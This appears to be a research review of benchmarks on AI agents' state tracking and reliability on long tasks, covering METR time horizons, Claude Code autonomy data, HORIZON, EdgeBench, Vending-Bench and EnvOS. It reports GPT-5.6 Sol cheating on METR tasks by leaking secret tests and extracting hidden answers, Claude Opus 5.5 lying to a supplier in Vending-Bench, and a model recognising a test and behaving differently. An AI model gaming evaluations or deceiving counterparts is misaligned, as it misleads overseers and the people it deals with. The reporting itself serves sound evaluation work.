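*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports the most recent results, for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In its test, StateBench, a model is given the starting values of several variables and up to 64,000 assignments, and must give the final values. The problems have four levels of difficulty. At the first level the variables keep their starting values, and at the second they receive new ones. At the third an assignment can add to a variable's current value, and at the fourth two variables can swap values.

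All four models did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the problem reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. When assignments overwrite old values, a model only has to find the last one for each variable. With additions and swaps, it has to follow every operation that affects the result, and missing one can make the answer wrong. Real programs and agents' work contain both kinds of dependence. For example, the current status of an order depends only on the last update, whereas a stock count that rises and falls depends on every update. The test included no earlier generation of leading models, so it shows how well current models do but not whether they have improved.

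*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a record that looks more like an agent's. A program plays a guessing game in which it searches for a hidden item by its attributes, and models then answer questions about the log of searches, guesses and feedback. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The tested models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models, but the pattern of errors is useful. On 128,000-token logs with a few turns and long tool outputs, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 68.2% of questions about the game's feedback and 25.3% of questions about the tool outputs. Fang and colleagues relate the difference to how much text a model has to go through to assemble an answer, which was about 500 tokens for the feedback questions and 11,400 for the tool output questions.

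The researchers also replaced the Pokémon names in the log with meaningless codes. On a task that required finding the items that satisfied every clue, GPT-4.1 had scored 30% to 40% on shorter logs with the real names. With codes, nearly every model dropped to almost zero, so some of the apparent tracking must have been prior knowledge about Pokémon. Prior knowledge could also help an agent guess correctly what a familiar-looking folder contains, but the same guess could be wrong on a system with an unusual layout.

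Access to tools does not eliminate the problem. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses in a notebook that keeps variables between turns. On part of the test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored only 4.38 points higher than a simpler agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Bookkeeping and perception

In nearly all of these experiments, the model receives the state or can compute it from what it has already received. The running-total task contains every number the model needs, and a StateBench problem lists every assignment. The tests therefore measure how well a model tracks information it already has much more than how well it checks its environment. A model could add thousands of numbers correctly and still make the Gemini CLI mistake, because the agent there needed to look for a fact that was missing from its record. Conversely, an agent that loses track after 10,000 tokens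 of file renames can list the folder to find the current names without reconstructing the changes.

The values in these tests also never change without an announcement, and a mistake has no effect outside the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that this affects how far the findings on self-conditioning carry over to agents, because the experiments that established the effect used altered histories and had no environment. In such an experiment, correcting the record removes the error completely. But if an agent has moved files to the wrong place, deleting that step from its record leaves the files where they are and removes the agent's only evidence of what happened to them.

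Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. They warn that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. In some of these cases, agents misjudged their progress because they relied on their own earlier output, which is an environment-state error if they act on the misjudgment, but in others they only repeated a fruitless search.

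## How long agents can work, and how long they are left alone

METR (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, can complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eleven hours. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a typical stretch of uninterrupted work by its coding agent Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The number of accidents depends both on what agents can do, which the first figure describes, and on what people let them do, which the second describes.

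### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times. An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.

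METR fits a logistic curve to the scores. In terms of the task length t, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The parameter h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which success is 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, about the ratio METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

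The curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but climbed steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

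A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages. The human times are also based on people who are new to the code. Someone who already knew it would need less time, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

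### From one hour to more than ten

GPT-5 reached a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, up from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes earlier that year. In November, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

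The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is so wide because METR has few long tasks and the best models already complete most of the tasks it has. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people differ. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out,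 raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

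### Why one model has three horizons

METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

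| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The shape of the curve explains the rest of the spread. Suppose β is 1 and METR has only eight-hour tasks. A model that completes 60% of them has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. At 90% the horizon is 72 hours, and at 97% it is 259. Once a model passes nearly every long task, a few changed verdicts can multiply the estimate, because the task length at which success would drop to half is far beyond anything METR has tested.

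METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

The lowest estimate, which scores cheating as failure, is the most relevant to environment-state errors because a shortcut can skip most of the work. An agent that finds the answer to a ten-hour task in the source code has not kept track of anything for the equivalent of ten hours. This scoring may still underrate how well the model understands its environment, since finding a hidden test suite takes a good understanding of it.

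### What finishing a long task implies

Optimists can argue from these results that an agent that finishes day-long tasks must either rarely lose track of the system it is working in or usually recover when it does, because otherwise its errors would have ruined the work. This argument doesn't require knowing how often the agent is wrong.

The argument puts a ceiling on the rate of errors that ruin a task. Suppose a long task takes 500 steps and any false belief the agent fails to correct spoils the result. To succeed half the time, the agent can make at most about one such error per 720 steps on average. On a 50-step task, the same success rate allows one per 73 steps. The true rate may be well below the ceiling, because agents also fail for lack of skill. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which looks more like missing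 ability than bad luck.

METR's choice of tasks strengthens the inference. Its typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent could hardly succeed at such tasks half the time while badly confused about the state of the code. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up.

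This is good evidence that agents have become better at tracking their environment well enough to finish tasks, but weaker evidence about accidents.

Agents with the same success rate can make very different numbers of mistakes. For example, an agent that makes a mistake every 720 steps and never repairs any has the same success rate as one that makes a mistake every 72 steps and repairs nine out of ten. Over 500 steps, the second agent makes about seven mistakes. On a test machine, these slow the agent down a little, but on a live system it could delete something before it repairs the mistake.

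METR also scores agents on the result. If an agent fixes a bug but deletes an unrelated folder, a program that checks only the bug fix will pass it. Developers can score task completion and unintended damage together. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures whether a model completes a difficult task without overwriting data it should have left alone.

METR's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, and METR acknowledges that they are much "cleaner" than real work. Anthropic describes the setting as idealised, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences. Nobody else changes the environment during a task, for example by renaming a database column, so an agent can rely on old observations more safely than it could in an office. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored on overall quality instead of by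 an automatic check.

People also need far more than a 50% success rate before they trust an agent with valuable data. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends to each other. Ord's analysis suggests that the 99% horizon could start anywhere from seconds to minutes.

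### Learning during a run

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (July 2026) comes closer to measuring how agents use feedback from their environment. It contains 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematics and games, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes and can submit its work to a separate judge, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

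The researchers measured learning speed as the improvement in score over two hours. A model could score well because it already knew the subject, so they used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally good. By this measure, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had released 221 days earlier. A trend line through the best models shows learning speed doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their best score so far, though newer models did not consistently submit more often.

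Another experiment tested whether the agents learned anything or just had more chances to get lucky. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 continuous hours or made six fresh two-hour attempts, with only the best counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 out of 100, and the best of the fresh attempts scored 36.1.

The EdgeBench results qualify the findings on self-conditioning. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, a record full of mistakes made most models less accurate. The record of a long EdgeBench run is also full of failures, yet agents did better when they kept it than when they started again. In one run that reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, but the score still climbed from 42.8 to 67.0. One likely reason for the difference is that EdgeBench agents learn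 from the judge which attempts failed, whereas nothing in the running-total task showed the models that their earlier answers were wrong.

The strongest agents also worked in a way that limits the harm from a false belief. They kept a copy of their best solution, changed one thing at a time and rolled back changes that didn't help. Weaker agents more often trusted their own tests too much or combined unrelated edits.

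But an agent that learns twice as fast doesn't necessarily make half as many errors. EdgeBench records the best score so far, so an agent that ruins its work in the sixth hour keeps the score it had already earned. The judge also gives regular, reliable corrections. An agent moving files on someone's laptop gets no such corrections and has to think to check its own work.

### How long people leave agents alone

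Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in actual use before it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. Anthropic calls this stretch a turn. A turn is often only part of a run, but its length shows how long the agent works without hearing from a person.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months before February 2026, and only the extreme turns became much longer. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and at least 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests they shortened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

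The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that ability was not the only cause and that users were also gaining trust and attempting harder tasks. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, exposure could grow a good deal even if models stopped improving, as users let agents do more of what they already can.

Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied a correction or missing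 technical context, so people do catch some of the agent's false beliefs this way.

For most mistakes, watching an agent work may be as effective as approving its actions in advance. Watching is worse for irreversible actions such as deletions, because people usually interrupt only after the agent has done what a refusal would have prevented.

Anthropic also had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude judged 0.8% of them to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would contain eight irreversible actions on average. The share of errors that lead to an irreversible action could be higher than 0.8%, because an agent may still be acting at step 400 on a false belief from step 10.

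A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The difference fits the critics' view that people supervise less as the work gets longer. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

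### Whether runs are growing as fast as the horizon

The longest turns grew about 1.8-fold in a little over three months. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months, which implies growth of about 1.75-fold over the same period. The two rates are almost equal, but the comparison is rough because METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Anthropic measures the elapsed time of a turn, and a faster model does more steps in the same time.

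Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the most ambitious Claude Code users in late 2025 got no reduction in the chance of failure per run. Their runs seem to have lengthened as fast as the horizon, and by the break-even rule that cancels the benefit of a better model. The typical user kept giving the agent jobs of under a minute, and the risk on those jobs should have fallen as the models improved.

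The number of runs probably added more to total exposure to errors than their length did. The number of Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks, which would double the number of errors if the error rate and use per person stayed the same. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, September 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its agents do three days of work for every day that a human researcher does. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts the time agents spend running, in eight-hour days, and not what they achieve. It is therefore a poor measure of productivity, but a fairly good measure of how much opportunity agents have to make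 mistakes. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that researchers often have several sessions going at once. A researcher who has to watch several agents may be slower to notice when one of them goes wrong.

Real work still seems to be harder for agents than METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's November figures, which show that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If those are hours of human work, the agents' 50% horizon on such tasks was no more than about four hours, well below the eleven hours METR had estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol months earlier.

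## What happens to reliability as tasks get longer

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones in nearly every test that varies task length. It is less clear how many of those failures come from false beliefs about the environment, because most tests only check whether the agent finished the task.

### Tasks of four lengths

Khanal and colleagues gave ten open-source models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks fall into four equal bands of up to 5 minutes of human work, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 usable runs. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% in the shortest band to 59.8% in the second and 50.5% in the third, then stayed about level at 52.1% in the longest.

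The curve may flatten because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. With partial credit for finished subtasks, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This fits the critics' view that more steps cause more failures, although software tasks also leave less room for error in other ways.

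Some of the failures on long tasks may be due to a token limit rather than errors. The harness stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, and long tasks are more likely to reach that limit.

Across the ten models in Khanal and colleagues' study, success on short tasks predicted success on long ones fairly well. The same four models led on both the shortest and longest tasks, the same two came last, and the rank correlation is about 0.8. Khanal and colleagues emphasise that the ranking still changes with length. GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, to fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. Its first place means little, though, because the top four were within two points of one another on the shortest tasks, which is less than the margin of error. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about one point apart on the shortest tasks, but on the longest Llama succeeded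 on 54.5% and Qwen on 34.3%, so a short test would not help someone choose between them for long tasks.

### Detecting when a run breaks down

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect the moment when a run falls apart. Their measure is the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of those calls that used tool i. A run counts as a breakdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in no more than 4% for any other model. Yet these two models had the best partial-credit scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes lead to breakdowns.

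The higher rates for the strongest models may have a simpler explanation. The threshold only detects whether an agent used at least four different tools within five calls, because five calls spread over three tools give an H of at most 1.52, while five calls that include four different tools give at least 1.92. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test would exceed the threshold, although that is a sensible way to work. An agent that repeats the same failing command has an H of zero, so it would go undetected. The Gemini CLI run would probably have gone undetected too, because this harness treats every shell command as the same tool. The higher rates are therefore not good evidence that the strongest models lose track of their environment more often.

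The second harness gave agents a notepad whose contents the model saw at every step. The notes did not clearly help any of the ten models on long tasks, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues blame the extra steps and text. Notes can also go out of date during a run, but the experiment did not test whether this mattered.

### Lengthening the same task

Comparing short tasks with different, longer ones mixes the effects of length and difficulty. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two in HORIZON, the benchmark they used to study how agents fail. They define a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. For example, buying headphones for under $200 from an online shop takes eight actions.

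They lengthened tasks in two ways. For operating systems and databases, they inserted necessary steps, such as permission checks, between the existing ones. For websites and simulated robot arms, they joined several independent tasks into one, so that the total length is

H*(s) = H*_1 + … + H*_s + ε(s)

where s is the number of tasks and ε(s) is the extra work of switching between them and checking that one has not disturbed another. An agent that can do each part needs few new skills for the whole, so most of any extra failure should come from length.

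Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs and plotted success against task length for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a slight increase in length on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. Success fell most steeply on robot-arm tasks. Across four increasing task lengths, the GPT-5 agents' success rate went from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and the Claude agents' from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

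These drops are much larger than a constant error rate would produce. If each level adds one task, an agent that completes a single task 93% of the time should complete two tasks 86% of the time and four about 74%.

But the robot agents could not see the results of their actions, such as a dropped block. The model received the positions of the objects and wrote a complete plan, which the simulator then carried out. These results therefore measure planning without feedback and are weak evidence about agents that observe the result of each step.

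The choice of starting tasks also exaggerates the decline a little. For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run. A model that completes a task once may fail it the next time, so success could fall below 100% even if the tasks stayed the same length. This effect seems too small to explain a collapse.

### Which failures grow with length

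One of the HORIZON failure types is close to an environment-state error. In this type, the agent misses a change in its environment or believes in a change that never happened, for example because it didn't notice that a command failed. Wang and colleagues found these failures in both short and long tasks, and report that they often get worse as tasks get longer.

Other types of failure occur mainly in long tasks. An agent may ignore an instruction that is still in its record, lose information that no longer fits there, or build on an earlier mistake. The last type overlaps with errors about the environment. One of its examples, an agent that mistakes a failed command for a successful one and then issues commands that depend on it, is almost the same as an example under failing to detect change. Errors about the environment are therefore spread over several categories, and their share of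 all failures can't be read from any single one.

The published runs show how different the failures can be:

- An agent working in a shop's administration pages saw the message "126 records found" and wrongly reported that there were 126 reviews. This was a false belief about the environment, and it arose within the first six steps.
- Another agent correctly identified the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, at step 32. It then left the page to look at video games and ran into the 60-step limit without ever reporting the total.
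- A third agent got an error page, described the error correctly, and went back to the same address twice.

Better knowledge of the environment would have helped only the first agent, because the other two had the facts they needed and failed to use them.

### Whether better models will be enough

Wang and colleagues think scaling up models will not be enough, because planning errors, forgetting and limited memory account for a large share of failures, and that share grows as tasks get longer.

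The conclusion does not follow, because the mix of failure causes shows why agents fail but not how often. Suppose a model fails 60 tasks out of 100, with 30 failures from planning, 20 from memory and 10 from misreading the environment. If its successor fails only 6, split 3, 2 and 1, the mix is unchanged although the newer model fails a tenth as often. Testing the conclusion would require giving the same lengthened tasks to several generations of models. Wang and colleagues plotted curves for only two models, both from 2025.

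Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the length of a task, while a model can attend to only so much text. This explains why long tasks are harder, but it doesn't show that models will fail to keep up as tasks get longer. METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to about eleven between early 2025 and summer 2026, which suggests that models have kept up so far. Developers change training methods and harnesses along with model size, so it is hard to tell how much scaling alone achieves. Some of the gains may come from the improvements in planning and memory that Wang and colleagues recommend.

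*UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, tests whether agents can work out hidden rules by exploring three environments. Agents average more than 60 tool calls in the standard version and more than 400 in the heaviest. People scored much higher than the agents, and according to the abstract, "simple scaling fails". The abstract also uses "scale" for the length of a run, so "scaling" may not refer to model size.

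The failure analysis is more relevant to errors about the state of the environment. Agents tended to get stuck on early assumptions and narrow strategies, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues call "in-context locking". An agent that holds on to its first guess about a system can gather more evidence without revising that guess. But in the later EdgeBench experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, one 12-hour run beat the best of six fresh attempts, which suggests that agents with good feedback can recover from their early mistakes.

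### Repeating the same task

An agent that completes a task nine times out of ten evidently has the necessary skill, so something must have gone wrong during the tenth run. Failures of this kind are closer to accidents than failures on tasks that the agent can never do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured them by having 15 models repeat the same tasks. They used GAIA's research questions and τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. For a task that an agent completes with frequency p, they define the consistency of the outcome as

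(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task that the agent completes nine times out of ten scores 0.64.

In the latest results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average scores for this kind of consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent completes only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 because it usually fails, so a high score is reassuring only if the agent also succeeds.

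Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, and newer models made only small gains on τ-bench.

The overall score is weaker evidence against the optimists than it looks, because it reflects more than mistakes. It also depends on how well agents predict their own success and handle reworded requests. Agents lose points for taking a different route to the right answer or using a different amount of computing, neither of which is a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the average because an average can hide rare disasters.

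The separate safety results are more encouraging. A language model judged whether each run broke a rule, for instance by exposing personal data or performing a destructive operation. The four most accurate agents broke a rule on 1% to 6% of tasks, and the three least accurate on 14% to 33%. But violations did not clearly become milder as accuracy rose. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. An agent might charge the wrong amount because it is mistaken about the order or because it misapplies the shop's policy, and the published results do not distinguish between these causes.

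Rabanser and colleagues also made tools time out or return errors, and 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate. Current agents therefore seem good at handling failures they can see, which is a different skill from noticing that a command has only partly worked without returning an error, or that an earlier observation is out of date.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

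In the first version of Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in early 2025, an agent ran a simulated vending machine business. The benchmark became known for runs that failed dramatically. In some, the agent misread a delivery schedule and believed that goods had arrived when they had not, and a small error like this could end months of simulated work.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder in some respects. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as possible. It must track what it has ordered, what has reached its storage room, what is in the machine and how much cash it has. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the first version, so any improvement is partly due to the harness.

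Andon Labs reports that the top models now use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline in performance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, and the record has risen by about $822 a month.

The spread of the results supports this. GPT-6 Astra's average comes from five runs and has a margin of $1,074. If one run had ended with nothing and the other four had ended with equal amounts, the standard deviation would be about $8,700 and the standard error about $3,900, so none of the runs can have come close to ending with nothing. If about half the messages are the agent's own actions, the agent took at least 7,500 steps without an error that ruined the business.

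Smaller errors remain common. Andon Labs remarks in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models misremember prices "all the time". An agent can apparently be wrong about many details and still run a profitable business, because a wrong price usually costs a few dollars and the agent can correct it with the next order.

A false statement by an agent does not prove that the agent was mistaken, because it may have been lying. To separate lies from honest errors, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices.

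How much money an agent earns also depends on much besides keeping track of stock. Good negotiation explains part of the difference between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Newer models do not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182.

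Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came twelfth in a test of running a simulated vending machine business for a year, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were staged, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It was right that it was in a simulation, and the test does include unreliable suppliers, so its low score doesn't show that it lost track of the business.

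### Whether the gap has narrowed

Whether the gap between short and long tasks has narrowed depends partly on the measure used. The table shows six of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested. The last column gives the failure rate on the longest tasks divided by the failure rate on the shortest.

| Model | Success, shortest tasks | Success, longest tasks | Drop in points | Failures multiply by |
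|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 11 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 13 | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 28 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% | 29 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 20 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 42 | 2.7 |

As tasks get longer, the two models that do best on long tasks lose the fewest percentage points, but their failure rates grow by about the same factor as those of weaker models. A constant error rate per step would produce this pattern, because the chance of failure grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps when errors are rare. Better models lose fewer points because they fail less often at every length.

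These models differ in strength but are not successive generations, and the best available evidence on change over time is indirect. On METR's curve with β set to 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes 92% of five-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, a gap of 72 points. With an 11.3-hour horizon, the figures are 99% and 74%, a gap of 25 points. Progress on Vending-Bench 2 also suggests that the gap between short and long tasks of fixed length has narrowed, and it very probably has.

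There is no comparable measurement for environment-state errors. They could have declined along with other failures, or they could make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Running several generations of models on the HORIZON tasks could help settle this, if someone counted how often each agent continued as though a failed command had worked.

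## Whether agents notice that the environment has changed

Current agents can usually discover that a value has changed if someone points them to it. Otherwise, they often act on the value they saw earlier, even when they could check the current one with a single click or command.

### How the tests work

In the basic experiment, an agent sees a value that its task depends on, such as the limit on an insurance payment. The researchers then change the value without telling the agent. When the agent later takes an action that depends on the value, they check whether it used the old value or the new one. The agent can look up the current value at any time, so it can still get the task right by checking again.

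Small timing errors can spoil such a test. If the value changes before the agent has seen the old one, the agent has no outdated observation to rely on. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the application show the old value first and change it at the agent's next relevant request. The logs confirm that the model received the old value, but logs cannot show that the model noticed it.

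The tests also need a comparison, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the change. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a test of coding agents, runs an agent up to a checkpoint, saves its record and files, and continues from there twice, with and without a change. In the main EnvOS comparisons, the value changes in every run and only the information shown just before the final action differs, so they measure which information helps an agent catch a change, not how much harm the change does.

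The failure rates in these tests apply only to runs in which something relevant changed at a bad moment. In ordinary work, most values stay the same between checks, so agents act on outdated values much less often than in these tests.

### Clinic bookings and insurance claims

In the first EnvOS task, an agent uses email, a calendar and a booking portal to book a suitable clinic appointment. After the agent has seen where a session takes place, the session moves. In the second task, the agent approves insurance claims, and the policy's payment limit changes after the agent has read it. The correct payment is

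approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

For example, suppose someone claims $900 on a policy with a $100 deductible, and the policy's limit falls from $700 to $500 after the agent first reads it. The correct payout is $500, but an agent that relies on its first reading approves $700.

Each model attempted each booking or claim once per condition:

| Task and model | Nothing extra shown | Reminder to re-check, with a link | Current value shown |
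|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 could do the booking task, since it succeeded almost every time it saw the new location. The reminder hardly helped because the agent followed the link in only 1 of the 16 runs with a reminder.

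The benefit of showing the location is unlikely to be due to chance. On 13 bookings, Opus 5 succeeded when it saw the new location and failed with the reminder, and the reverse never happened. If the two displays were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 4,000 tries. It remains significant after correcting for the study's 12 tests. However, part of the benefit may come from saving actions, because the agent had only 48 per booking and did not have to use any to find the new location.

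In all ten runs of the insurance claims task, Opus 5 reread the policy after the limit changed, without being shown anything extra. Sonnet 5 did so in one run and applied the old limit in the other nine. When the policy was shown again at the approval step, Sonnet 5 got nine claims right. This improvement was statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for all 12 tests.

Opus 5 may have re-checked in the insurance task but not in the clinic task because of how the instructions were worded. The insurance instructions refer to the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy could change, and the clinic instructions contain no such hint. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

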